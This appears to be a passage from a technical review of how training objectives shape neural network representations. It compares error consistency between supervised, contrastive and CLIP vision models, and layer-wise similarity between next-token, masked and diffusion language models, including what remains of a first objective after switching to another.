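On every dataset, changing the training pictures reduced kappa more than changing the architecture, although the difference was tiny for silhouettes. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts. For example, if grass usually appears with dogs in the training set, a contrastive network and a supervised one could both fail to recognize a dog on a beach.

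### Different training, better ensembles

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, studied 82 models trained in increasingly different ways. For their main comparison, they chose models with 74 to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, so that differences in accuracy would have little effect. They paired each one with a supervised ResNet-50 (76.5%) and counted the pictures that only one of the two got right. They also averaged each pair's scores to form an ensemble. The table shows some of the results, with kappa calculated from the accuracies and the disagreement. ALIGN, like CLIP, was trained on captioned pictures.

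| Second model | Its accuracy (%) | Only one right (%) | Kappa | Ensemble accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, new random start | 76.2 | 8.5 | 0.76 | 77.3 |
| SimCLR, fine-tuned | 75.6 | 12.8 | 0.65 | 78.4 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 74.6 | 14.7 | 0.60 | 78.9 |
| Small CLIP, linear classifier | 75.7 | 16.9 | 0.54 | 80.4 |
| Large CLIP, zero-shot | 76.6 | 21.4 | 0.40 | 83.2 |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | 75.5 | 23.0 | 0.37 | 83.4 |

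Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues conclude that mistakes become less correlated as training methods diverge. The effect is clear when models differ in both objective and dataset, but much weaker when only the objective differs. SimCLR, which was trained on the same images as ResNet-50, disagreed with it on 12.8% of images, less than the supervised transformer did and about as often as Inception-v3 (12.7%), a supervised convolutional network. SimCLR was the only contrastive model in this accuracy range trained on ImageNet alone, and fine-tuning on labels may have made its mistakes more like ResNet-50's.

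The ensemble's gains in accuracy come from pictures that only one model gets right. ResNet-50 and ALIGN were both right on about 64.5% of pictures, and only one was right on another 23%. Always trusting the right model would therefore give 87.5% accuracy; the actual ensemble reached 83.4%. For two ResNet-50s, the limit would be only 80.6%.

An ensemble benefits most when each model is confident on the pictures it gets right. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that CLIP was stronger on human-made objects and ResNet-50 on classes from nature, they think because CLIP's training data was collected separately. Even weak models can help an ensemble if they are different enough. Starting with a model that had 82.9% accuracy, the researchers reached 86.7% by adding only models that scored no more than 77.4%.

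However, lower error overlap doesn't guarantee a larger gain. *LE-GDA* (2026) combines classifiers built on different layers of CLIP. Across its experiments, lower overlap with a final-layer classifier's mistakes barely predicted the improvement from combining the classifiers (rank correlation 0.22, not statistically significant).

### Similar features, different mistakes

Two networks can have nearly identical representations according to CKA and still make different mistakes. A shared feature with large variance, such as brightness, can dominate the score and keep it high even if one network distinguishes dogs from cats by their ears and the other by their fur.

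Models with very different representations can also give the same answers. In the earlier example of cars and birds, models A and C had a CKA as low as 0.01 because only C recorded colour. If both models' classifiers use only the type unit, the models still give the same answer for every picture.

Real networks show a similar mismatch. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared a ResNet with six models, including CLIP and SimCLR, and found that CKA and error consistency were poorly correlated.

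The classifier, as well as the features, affects which mistakes a model makes. In the table above, large CLIP had a kappa of 0.40 with ResNet-50 when it named pictures by matching them to text. With a linear classifier trained on ImageNet labels instead, its kappa was 0.48. Its accuracy also rose to 85.0%, which lowered the highest possible kappa to about 0.73, so the change in accuracy can't explain the increase.

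Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying Task-Relevant Representational Similarity Using Decision Variable Correlation*, argue that classifiers also affected the earlier comparisons. They found an average kappa of 0.23 between supervised networks, about the same as the 0.22 between recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys. They attribute the much higher kappas others had found between networks to biases in the classifiers. If so, the similar mistakes of contrastive and supervised networks are weaker evidence of similar features than they first appear.

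Two networks that give identical answers don't necessarily work the same way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues compare them to two sorting algorithms that always produce the same list by different steps.

### Which models make human-like mistakes?

For the 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues collected 85,120 responses from 90 people and tested 52 models on 17 datasets. CLIP's mistakes were most like people's, with an average kappa of 0.281. Supervised networks trained on 14 million pictures scored up to 0.252, compared with 0.208 for an ordinary ResNet-50. SimCLR scored about 0.18, and the other contrastive networks scored between 0.138 and 0.177.

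More data didn't always raise kappa. Noisy Student, which was trained on 300 million pictures labeled by another network, was the most accurate model on the altered pictures but had a kappa of only 0.169. Dataset size still had a clear effect on kappa in a regression across all 52 models. Whether training was supervised or self-supervised had no significant effect by itself, but it did interact with dataset size.

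CLIP's success seems to depend on the combination of its loss and its transformer architecture, and perhaps on its data as well. A CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder did poorly on most of the altered pictures. Training an ordinary ResNet-50 on labels produced by CLIP didn't make that network's mistakes much more human-like.

Many of these differences are too small to trust. Klein and colleagues recalculated the 2021 scores on thousands of random resamples of the trials. The gap between people and models remained, but every model's 95% confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. In their simulations, even 400 pictures gave an interval about 0.2 wide for a true kappa of 0.5. They recommend at least 1,000 pictures per comparison, with accuracy near 75%. The 0.03 difference between SimCLR and ResNet-50 is therefore probably not worth interpreting.

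Later studies still find a gap between models and people. *LAION-C* (2025), which uses new distortions designed to challenge models trained on web-scale data, reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped the 2021 distortions by how difficult people found them. Models trained on images and text were the most consistently human-like, but no model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other.

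Higher accuracy doesn't reliably make a model's mistakes more like people's. Athreya and Malladi (2026, *More Accurate, Less Human*) tested 45 models on silhouettes, and 34 were more accurate than the human observers. Only four, all closed commercial models, matched people's errors as closely as people matched each other's (an average kappa of 0.489). Across the models, accuracy and kappa with people had a rank correlation of 0.38.

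Among the encoders, CLIP nearly reached the human level of agreement, while the masked-image models MAE and BEiT had the lowest kappas. SigLIP was more accurate than people, but its errors matched theirs much less closely than CLIP's did, even though both models learned from captions. The test had only 80 pictures, so these rankings are uncertain, but the difference between CLIP and SigLIP suggests that captions alone don't explain human-like mistakes.

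Greater accuracy may even make networks less like brains. Qian and colleagues took pairs of categories, such as cars and planes, and found the direction in each network's features that best separated them. They did the same for neurons in two monkeys, then checked whether pictures that fell closer to one category in the networks also did so in the neurons. The average correlation was 0.57 between the two monkeys but 0.29 between monkeys and networks, and it was lower for networks with higher ImageNet accuracy (rank correlation −0.70). All 43 networks learned from ImageNet labels, so this comparison didn't test other objectives. Training on larger datasets didn't make the networks more like the monkeys, in contrast to the 2021 results for human mistakes.

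### Human judgements of similarity

Networks can also be compared with people without relying on a classifier, by using people's judgements of which objects are alike. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) used 4.7 million judgements about pictures of 1,854 objects. For each judgement, a person saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. The study used these choices to estimate how different each pair of objects seemed to people, then compared the estimates with the distances between the objects' representations in 24 trained networks.

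An ordinary correlation between the two sets of distances hardly distinguished the objectives. It was about 0.4 for both supervised and contrastive networks and 0.5 for CLIP, though only 0.1 for MAE. Takahashi and colleagues then tried a harder test, in which an algorithm had to match people's objects to the network's without knowing which was which. It looked for the matching $\Gamma$ that best preserved the distances:

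$$\min_{\Gamma}\sum_{i,j,k,l}(D_{ij}-D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the distance between objects $i$ and $j$ for people, $D'_{kl}$ is the distance between $k$ and $l$ in the network, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the weight on matching $i$ with $k$. If people see lions and tigers as similar and hammers as very different from both, the algorithm looks for three objects in the network with the same distances between them.

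The best CLIP models matched about 20% of objects correctly and some supervised networks matched about 10%, compared with 0.05% by chance. Every self-supervised network was at chance. The self-supervised contrastive networks did capture some broader structure. In the matchings that scored best on categories, they put about 25% of objects in the right category, such as animals or tools. Chance was about 15%, and most CLIP and supervised models scored over 40%. MAE was at chance on categories too.

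CLIP was trained on different data from the other networks, so its lead can't be attributed to captions alone. The evidence for labels is better controlled. Two SimCLR networks trained on ImageNet matched objects at chance, but matched about 10% correctly after fine-tuning on labels for the same images. Labels therefore seem to add fine distinctions that people also make and that SimCLR's loss doesn't reward. The matching algorithm is somewhat unreliable, since several CLIP and supervised models also scored at chance in the matching that best preserved distances. But even when Takahashi and colleagues chose each network's most accurate matching, no self-supervised network matched more than 1.5% of objects correctly.

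## How do next-token, masked-token and encoder-decoder language models differ layer by layer?

Language models with different objectives tend to have similar early layers, as image networks do, while their later layers increasingly reflect the objective. A next-token model gradually replaces information about the current word with a prediction of the next one. A masked model partly loses information about the current word and then recovers it. But these models also differ in which words they can use as context, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between their layers comes from what they predict.

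### The prediction target and the attention mask

In a transformer, the attention mask determines which tokens each token can attend to. Causal models mask out later tokens, so in "The brown dog sleeps on the grass", the representation of "dog" can't include information from "sleeps". Masked models usually let every token attend to tokens on both sides.

Next-token prediction needs a left-only attention mask, because otherwise the network could copy the next word from the input instead of predicting it. Masked prediction works with either left-only or bidirectional attention, since the hidden word isn't in the input. *Unified Language Model Pre-training for Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2019) describes a single network that learned to fill in hidden words under several attention masks, including a left-only one. Because training under every mask shaped the same parameters,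 we can't tell from this network what each mask would have produced alone.

In *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*, Artetxe, Du and colleagues (2022) trained a separate network for each combination on the same data for 100 billion tokens. For masked prediction with left-only attention, they moved the hidden words to the end of the text but kept their original position codes. The network could then use words on both sides to predict a hidden word, but the visible words still couldn't attend to later ones. The table shows the 355-million-parameter networks' average accuracy on six language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning.

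| Prediction target | Attention in pretraining | Fine-tuned with the same attention (%) | Fine-tuned with the other attention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | Left only | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| Hidden words | Left only | 85.2 | 85.1 |
| Hidden words | Both sides | 88.0 | 81.0 |

Changing the target under left-only attention made a difference of 0.6 points, while giving the masked model two-sided attention added 2.8 points. The attention mask therefore seems to matter more than the target for this use. The masked models predicted only 15% of the tokens, though, so they learned from fewer predictions. Task scores also don't measure how similar the representations are.

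The last column shows that the two standard kinds of model depend heavily on the attention they were trained with. Switching it lowered each one's score by about 8 points, even at 6.7 billion parameters.

### One architecture, three objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) make the most direct comparison of representations in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained the same six-layer transformer on next-token prediction, masked prediction and translation into German, using the same English sentences and starting parameters each time. In the translation model, they analysed only the encoder, not the decoder that produces the German sentence. The findings also held for other starting parameters, several dataset sizes and translation into French.

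They first estimated how much each layer reveals about the current word. They collected representations of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces, and sorted these into 10,000 clusters. The mutual information between the word $W$ and the cluster $C$ is

$$I(W;C)=\sum_{w,c}p(w,c)\,\log_2\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Suppose the only words are "is" and "was", and they are equally common. If every cluster contains just one of the words, the cluster determines the word, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If each cluster is a 90–10 mixture, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits, and if each is an even mixture, it is 0.

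In the next-token model, information about the current word fell steadily from layer to layer. The translation encoder lost much less, presumably because the decoder needs information about which words to translate. The masked model lost information at first and then regained it in the top two layers.

Voita and colleagues also measured information about the target word, the one each language model had to predict. For the masked model, they used positions where the training procedure had replaced the original word with a random one, so that the input and target words differed. In both models, information about the input word fell with depth while information about the target word rose. The masked model had two fairly distinct stages, first incorporating context and then predicting the word.

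A whole layer can't contain more information about the input than the layer before it. Voita and colleagues therefore infer that the masked model recovers a word's identity from the other tokens in the sentence. The information may instead have been present all along in a form that the clusters didn't capture. A second test checked whether a representation's nearest neighbours were the same word. It gave the same pattern, but it also depends on distances and could miss the same information.

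Nearest neighbours also showed what other information each layer encodes. In the next-token model, information about the previous word faded as information about the next one formed. The model first built up the grammatical structure of the text to the left, then lost it. In the masked model, the influence of the words on either side was strongest at the second layer. The translation encoder best preserved a word's position in the sentence.

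Voita and colleagues compared the models using PWCCA, a form of canonical correlation analysis. It finds linear combinations of units in two networks that vary together, then takes a weighted average of their correlations. Changing the objective produced much larger differences than changing the random starting parameters. Kornblith and colleagues showed that measures of this type can fail when a network has more units than there are test inputs, but this comparison used over 100,000 tokens and only 512 units.

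The masked model and the translation encoder were the closest pair. Voita and colleagues suggest this is because both use context from both sides and both have to identify the current word, to restore or translate it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the next-token model differs in both respects. Adding a masked model with left-only attention would help. If it stayed close to the translation encoder, the need to identify the current word would be the likelier cause, and if it moved towards the next-token model, the attention mask would be.

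A third difference between the objectives is that masked training corrupts the input. Rare words strongly influenced the representations of other words in the first layer of the translation encoder and throughout the next-token model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. When Voita and colleagues randomly replaced 10% of the input words while training the translation and next-token models, this extreme influence disappeared. Noise in the input can therefore explain this difference without a change to the target or the mask.

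### Families of pretrained models

*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) compared public models from four families. GPT predicts the next word, BERT predicts masked words, ELMo predicts the next word in each direction separately and joins the results, and XLNet predicts words in random orders. Models from different families had fairly similar representations as measured by CKA, especially in their lower layers. Their individual units were very different, though units in one layer of a model often closely matched units in its other layers.

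One version of ELMo used transformers instead of the original recurrent network. Apart from the other ELMo models, it was most similar to GPT and less similar to BERT and XLNet. Since all four are transformers, this suggests the objective has a considerable effect. But each half of ELMo can use only one side of the text, so the target and the attention mask again change together.

The families also had different training data, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge as a possible cause of the grouping. Even untrained GPT-2 and XLNet networks resembled members of their own family more than those of other families, so some of the grouping comes from details of the architecture. Researchers have since trained matched encoders and decoders on the same data, so differences between those models can't come from the training data.

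### Why decoders look compressed in the middle

Language models with left-only attention are usually called decoders, and those with two-sided attention encoders. In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) compared their anisotropy, the share of variance along the single most important direction:

$$\text{anisotropy}=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the centred representations, from largest to smallest. A score near 1 means that the representations vary almost entirely along one line. In BERT and two similar encoders, anisotropy was fairly even across layers. In decoders such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, it peaked in the middle layers.

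They also estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions that the representations occupy locally. For each point, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In $d$ dimensions, the fraction of points with a ratio below $\mu$ is $1-\mu^{-d}$, so the median ratio is $2^{1/d}$. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first in one dimension, but only 7% farther in ten. Averaged over layers, the intrinsic dimension of decoders rose early in training and later fell. They reported no corresponding measurements for encoders, so we can't attribute this pattern to next-token prediction.

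Much of the peak in anisotropy probably comes from a single token. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the first token of a text often has enormous activations in a decoder's middle layers. Let $M$ be its squared length and $R$ the total squared length of the other tokens. Without centring, they proved that

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}\ \ge\ \frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}$$

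where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. If 99 tokens have length 1 and the first has length 100, anisotropy is at least 0.99, however varied the other 99 are.

When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the update that creates these activations in Llama 3 8B, the compression disappeared. The entropy of the representations, which is low when a few directions dominate, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. High anisotropy in a decoder's middle layers is therefore weak evidence that it represents ordinary words in fewer dimensions than BERT does. They studied only decoders, so they couldn't test whether the training target or the attention mask causes the contrast with encoders.

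### The middle layers are often the most useful

Voita and colleagues thought that next-token prediction might be a poor way to pretrain a model, because the model's top layers discard the current word and hold only a guess at the next. Taking features from earlier layers reduces this problem. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some middle layer beat the last one, by an average of 2% to 16%. This was true of BERT as well as of decoders.

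The models differed more in how their layers compress a text. In Pythia, a decoder, the entropy of the token representations dropped sharply in the middle layers, while in BERT it stayed high throughout. Mamba, which uses recurrence instead of attention, compressed the text less than Pythia in the middle layers, and its entropy varied less from layer to layer.

Skean and colleagues attribute the drop to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the ones before it. Their best evidence comes from AIM, an image transformer trained to predict the next patch, which had a similar drop in entropy. AIM's middle layers classified images best, while accuracy in DINOv2, MAE, BEiT and a supervised transformer rose through to the last layer. But Walmer and colleagues had found that BEiT classified images best at block 8 of 12.

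The result for Mamba is a problem for this explanation. Mamba also learns by predicting the next token, so autoregressive training evidently isn't enough to produce a deep drop in entropy. Next-token prediction combined with attention seems a more likely cause, which would also fit the role of the first token in Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' experiments.

### Three decoders and an encoder

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) is a small study of newer models, first posted in August 2026. It compared three decoders (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B) and the encoder of FLAN-T5, an encoder-decoder model, on 24 pairs of related or synonymous concepts. The table shows similarity in the middle layers and a control using untrained versions of two of the models.

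| Measure | Two decoders | A decoder and FLAN-T5 | Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 | Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.16–0.42 | 0.013–0.11 | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.19–0.43 | 0.10–0.40 | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

The decoders are clearly more similar to one another than to the FLAN-T5 encoder when similarity is measured by CKA, but the ranges of decoder-to-decoder and decoder-to-encoder scores overlap almost completely when it is measured by nearest neighbours.

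The untrained models' high score is a good reason to distrust CKA here. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes it to a few activation dimensions that become very large during training and dominate CKA in the trained models. C's colour unit likewise dominated the comparison of models A and C when it was ten times larger. CKA is also biased upward when there are few inputs, which may have inflated the untrained score.

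The results of a third test were consistent with those from CKA. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to translate one model's activations into another's, then checked whether the result was closest to the right question out of 20. The match was correct 45 to 50% of the time between decoders but only 5% of the time, the chance rate, from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5. The test used 20 questions and only one pair involving FLAN-T5, so the evidence is suggestive at best. FLAN-T5 also differs from the decoders in its training data, prediction target and attention, and the study can't show which of these differences matters.

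### Where to read each kind of model

Middle layers give a fairer comparison of next-token and masked models than final layers, where a next-token model predicts the next word and a masked model reconstructs the current one. For next-token models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that classification and similar tasks worked best at 25 to 75% of the model's depth, though predicting the next word needed every layer. For a masked model, the best layers to compare are probably those after it has incorporated the context but before it reconstructs the word, with unmasked text as input.

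The top layer of a translation encoder is a more reasonable place to read representations, because it passes information to a decoder instead of predicting a word directly, but it may not be the best layer. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes a study of four encoder-decoder models in which improvements in matching brain activity never peaked in the final layer. Layers at the same depth can also do different things in different models. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early layers of diffusion language models change the representations very little.

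It is therefore better to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other. If researchers want a single score, they should choose the layer pair using one set of texts and measure its similarity on another, because the highest similarity among several hundred pairs will be partly due to chance.

The choice of token also matters. At "dog" in the example sentence, a masked and a causal model would have different representations even if they had learned the same things about dogs, because only the masked model can use the later words. At "grass", both can use the whole sentence. Averaging over all the tokens is another option, but in a decoder the average should leave out the first one. When Cárdenas Piepereit included it, almost any two words had a cosine similarity close to 1.

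## Does a language model keep traces of its first objective after training on another?

A language model often keeps traces of its first objective, sometimes through billions of tokens of training on the new one. The traces don't always make the model worse, and in some experiments they seem to make it better.

Switching a network's objective during training is a better way to test for traces of the first objective than comparing public models, which usually differ in data, size and attention mask as well as objective. Suppose two networks start from the same parameters and read the same texts. One learns next-token prediction and then masked prediction, while the other learns masked prediction throughout. Both end up predicting hidden words from the context on both sides. If they differ more than two networks trained only on masked prediction would, the initial next-token training must be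 the cause. Voita and colleagues found different phases in the layers of next-token and masked models, but they trained each network on only one objective, so they couldn't test whether training on a second would erase the pattern.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks called Ettin, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on about 2 trillion tokens. Each pair had an encoder trained on masked prediction and a decoder trained on next-token prediction, each with its usual attention mask. The two networks otherwise had the same architecture, data and training recipe. The researchers then trained each finished network on the other's objective for 50 billion tokens.

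Converting the decoders didn't close the gap. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, they scored about the same as before conversion. An encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, while an unconverted decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. Conversion helped much more on MS MARCO, a search test, where the converted 400-million-parameter decoder scored 41.4 and the original encoder scored 42.2.

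Converted encoders also fell behind at generating text, matching the decoders at 68 million parameters but trailing by more than 6 points at 1 billion. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the largest converted encoder scored 18.9 and the decoder 32.0. The largest networks had only about a third as much retraining as the others, which may explain part of the gap. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the converted encoder led 37.0 to 27.0, so its masked training didn't hurt it on every test.

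Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) viewed switching more favourably in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*. They trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters on the same texts in the same order, and fine-tuned them all with two-sided attention. Masked training was generally better for representing text, especially for question answering and sentence classification. Next-token training did at least as well at labelling individual words, such as names. Models trained this way also learned faster at first, leading on sentence classification and question answering for about the first 10,000 of 42,000 steps, and were less sensitive to the fine-tuning learning rate.

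Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that combining the objectives worked best for a fixed amount of computation. Models that spent the first quarter of training on next-token prediction and the rest on masked prediction reliably beat models that used masked prediction throughout. The researchers also took two finished models, one trained on each objective, and gave both another 22,000 steps of masked prediction. The former next-token model was then better at classifying sentences and labelling words, and had caught up on question answering and search.

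Those 22,000 steps amount to about 52 billion tokens, almost exactly the retraining that Ettin's decoders received. But Ettin's decoders had first trained on about 2 trillion tokens of next-token prediction, compared with 100 billion in the other study. Weller and colleagues think the smaller study favoured next-token training because predicting every token lets a model learn more from limited data. That is plausible, but a network with twenty times as much initial training may also be harder to change. Neither study tested amounts of initial training between these two.

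### A next-token detour

In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) compared the networks' layers directly, because test scores can't show whether a trace remains inside a network. They started from encoders already trained on masked prediction and adapted them to medical text. They trained one copy on next-token prediction with left-only attention, then returned it to masked prediction with two-sided attention for a tenth as many tokens. The baseline used masked prediction throughout, with the same data and computation.

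The detour raised a 150-million-parameter model's average score on eight French medical tasks from 58.9 to 61.6. In English the gains were only 0.3 to 0.8 points, perhaps because the starting model had already seen medical text.

To find out which layers had changed, Touchent and de la Clergerie measured divergence, defined as 1 − CKA, between the detour model and the baseline. Two masked runs with different random seeds also diverge, so they divided by that amount:

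$$r_\ell=\frac{1-\mathrm{CKA}(\text{detour}_\ell,\ \text{masked}_\ell)}{1-\mathrm{CKA}(\text{masked}'_\ell,\ \text{masked}_\ell)}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer and masked′ is the run with the other seed. A ratio of 1 means that the detour changed the representations no more than a new seed did. Across layers 0 to 7, the detour changed them more than nine times as much as a new seed did, with ratios for single layers between 5 and 44. In the middle and late layers, the ratio was close to 1.

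Over the whole network, divergence was about 56.5%, compared with 49.7% between seeds. The difference looks small because the later layers vary so much between seeds. The early layers are normally very stable, which helps explain the large ratios. Divergence can't exceed 100%, so a layer with a ratio of 44 must have differed by less than 2.3% between seeds.

The trace also lasted. Between 1.5 billion and 9.5 billion tokens of renewed masked prediction, overall divergence changed by only 0.6 points. By then, the renewed training had lasted almost as long as the intervening training on the other objective.

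Touchent and de la Clergerie froze parts of the 22-layer French model, so that training couldn't change them, to test whether the early layers caused the better scores.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Masked prediction throughout | 58.9 |
| Detour | 61.6 |
| Detour, layers 0–7 frozen during next-token phase | 59.3 |
| Detour, layers 8–14 frozen during next-token phase | 61.2 |
| Detour, layers 0–7 frozen during return to masking | 61.2 |

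Freezing layers 0 to 7 during the next-token phase removed most of the benefit, leaving a result that was not statistically distinguishable from the baseline. Freezing layers 8 to 14 made little difference. This is good evidence that the next-token phase helps by changing the early layers, but the experiment lacks a control that freezes layers 0 to 7 in the masked baseline. If that also lowered performance by about two points, the experiment would show only that early layers matter for learning medical text, whatever the objective.

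The benefit depends on more than the early layers, however. On one French task, a linear classifier scored 39.9 on the detour model's frozen features and 32.8 on the baseline's. When Touchent and de la Clergerie copied layers 0 to 7 from the detour model into the baseline, the score fell to 31.9. Copying layers 8 to 14 raised it to 35.3. The later layers had evidently adapted to the early ones during training, so neither group works as well when combined with layers from another model.

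They attribute the changes to the number of predictions. In next-token training, a model learns from every token, while the masked baseline learned from 30% of them, and from 15% in the final phase. But the detour also changed the attention mask, so the experiment can't confirm this explanation.

A test in the opposite direction gave a loosely consistent result. Gemma-3, a small decoder, was switched from next-token prediction to masked prediction and back, and its final divergence was 26.3%. A French encoder of similar size had a divergence of 67.2% after switching from masked prediction to next-token prediction and back. Next-token training may erase traces more thoroughly because it corrects the network at every position. However, the two models differ in architecture, language and original data, and the comparison doesn't subtract the divergence that a new random seed would cause.

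### Diffusion models with and without a next-token past

Diffusion language models are a larger example. In training, a program masks a random share of the words in a text, anywhere from none to all, and the network learns to restore them. To write a new text, the network starts from a row of masks and fills them in over many steps. The objective is close to BERT's, except that the share of masked words varies.

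Goel and colleagues compared three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. LLaDA learned by diffusion from the start, Qwen2.5 learned next-token prediction, and Dream started with Qwen2.5's parameters and then trained by diffusion. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between each token's representations in consecutive layers. In LLaDA, the similarities formed a plateau above 0.95 across layers 1 to 13. Qwen2.5 and Dream had no such plateau, and Dream's similarities were close to Qwen2.5's at every depth.

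They then skipped the layers that changed the representation least while the models solved problems, never skipping two adjacent layers. The table gives the share of its original score that each model kept, averaged over two mathematics and two programming tests.

| Model | 2 layers skipped (%) | 4 layers skipped (%) | 6 layers skipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, instruction-tuned | 102 | 93 | 92 |
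| Dream, base | 78 | 65 | 17 |
| Dream, instruction-tuned | 85 | 29 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 85 | 43 | 5 |

LLaDA lost very little performance, while Qwen2.5 and both versions of Dream had almost stopped working by six layers. Goel and colleagues think diffusion training made Dream somewhat more tolerant than Qwen2.5, because the base version of Dream declined more slowly. But their Qwen2.5 was instruction-tuned, so the instruction-tuned Dream is the fairer comparison, and it did no better than Qwen2.5. Dream's initial next-token training therefore seems to matter more than its later diffusion training.

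The contrast between LLaDA and Qwen2.5 is harder to interpret. The models had different training data and recipes, and skipping six layers removes a smaller share of LLaDA's 32 layers than of Qwen2.5's 28. With only one model of each kind, the contrast might not be due to the objective.

Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, reduced these problems by comparing LLaDA with Llama 3.1 8B, which has nearly the same architecture. LLaDA's early layers were again nearly identical to each other, while Llama's weren't. They also trained two models with 160 million parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the objective, and concluded that diffusion training caused the difference.

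They also found that high similarity doesn't mean the early layers are idle. Much of LLaDA's similarity comes from one unit whose very large activations dominate the cosine similarity. Leaving this unit out of the calculation lowered the similarity, although LLaDA's layers still resembled one another more than Llama's did. Removing the unit from the model cut accuracy on a small set of mathematics problems from 83% to 0%.

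Skipping neighbouring layers can be just as damaging. In Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, LLaDA solved seven of ten problems when intact and none without its first four blocks. Removing one block at a time left an average accuracy of 61%. Ten problems is a very small test, but Goel and colleagues saw a similar effect when they skipped eight layers. LLaDA kept 94% of its GSM8K score when they spaced the skipped layers out, but only 40% when they allowed neighbouring layers to be skipped.

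### How a trace can survive a successful switch

Dream is a capable diffusion model, so keeping Qwen2.5's layer pattern evidently didn't stop it from learning the new objective. Training changes a parameter only if the change lowers the current loss. If a next-token model's early features already help with filling in masked words, the loss creates no pressure to replace them.

Dream's design also protects those features. *Dream 7B* (2025) explains that Dream still predicts each word from the representation at the position before it, so that diffusion training doesn't disrupt what the original model learned. Dream's resemblance to Qwen2.5 is therefore partly deliberate, which makes it weaker evidence that traces persist by themselves.

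A network can also keep its general pattern but solve particular problems differently. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied Qwen2.5 and Dream on problems that both models solved. They estimated how much each connection between a model's components contributed to the right answer, and kept the 1,000 most important for each model. The table shows roughly how many of these connections the two models shared, calculated from the reported overlap, and the average layer of the important components.

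| Task | Shared connections | Average layer, Qwen2.5 | Average layer, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name in a story | 320 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Choosing a later year | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Filling a gap in a text | 370 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |

A model can solve the name and year tasks using only the words on the left, but the other two tasks depend on the whole sequence. For those two, the important components moved about ten layers earlier. The same shift appeared between LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA, a diffusion model made from it. The number of shared connections is a less reliable guide, since Dream kept more of them for filling gaps than for choosing names.

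The inherited connections still mattered in the name task. When Kong and colleagues removed the ones that Dream shared with Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 28.1%, compared with 92.4% when they removed the same number of other connections at random. On the arithmetic task, where the two models had almost nothing in common, Dream solved 47.7% of all the problems and Qwen2.5 solved 23.6%. Dream's new approach may explain the improvement, but Dream was also trained on new data, and Kong and colleagues don't attribute the changes to the objective alone.

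Preserving the old representation can make it easier to switch objectives. In *Don't Retrain—Align*, Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3 models to diffusion using a loss term like REPA's. At every layer, this term penalises differences in direction between each token's representation and the one in a frozen copy of the original next-token model. On HumanEval, a programming test, the penalty raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 31.1 to 40.5 with ten attempts per problem. It also made training up to four times faster.

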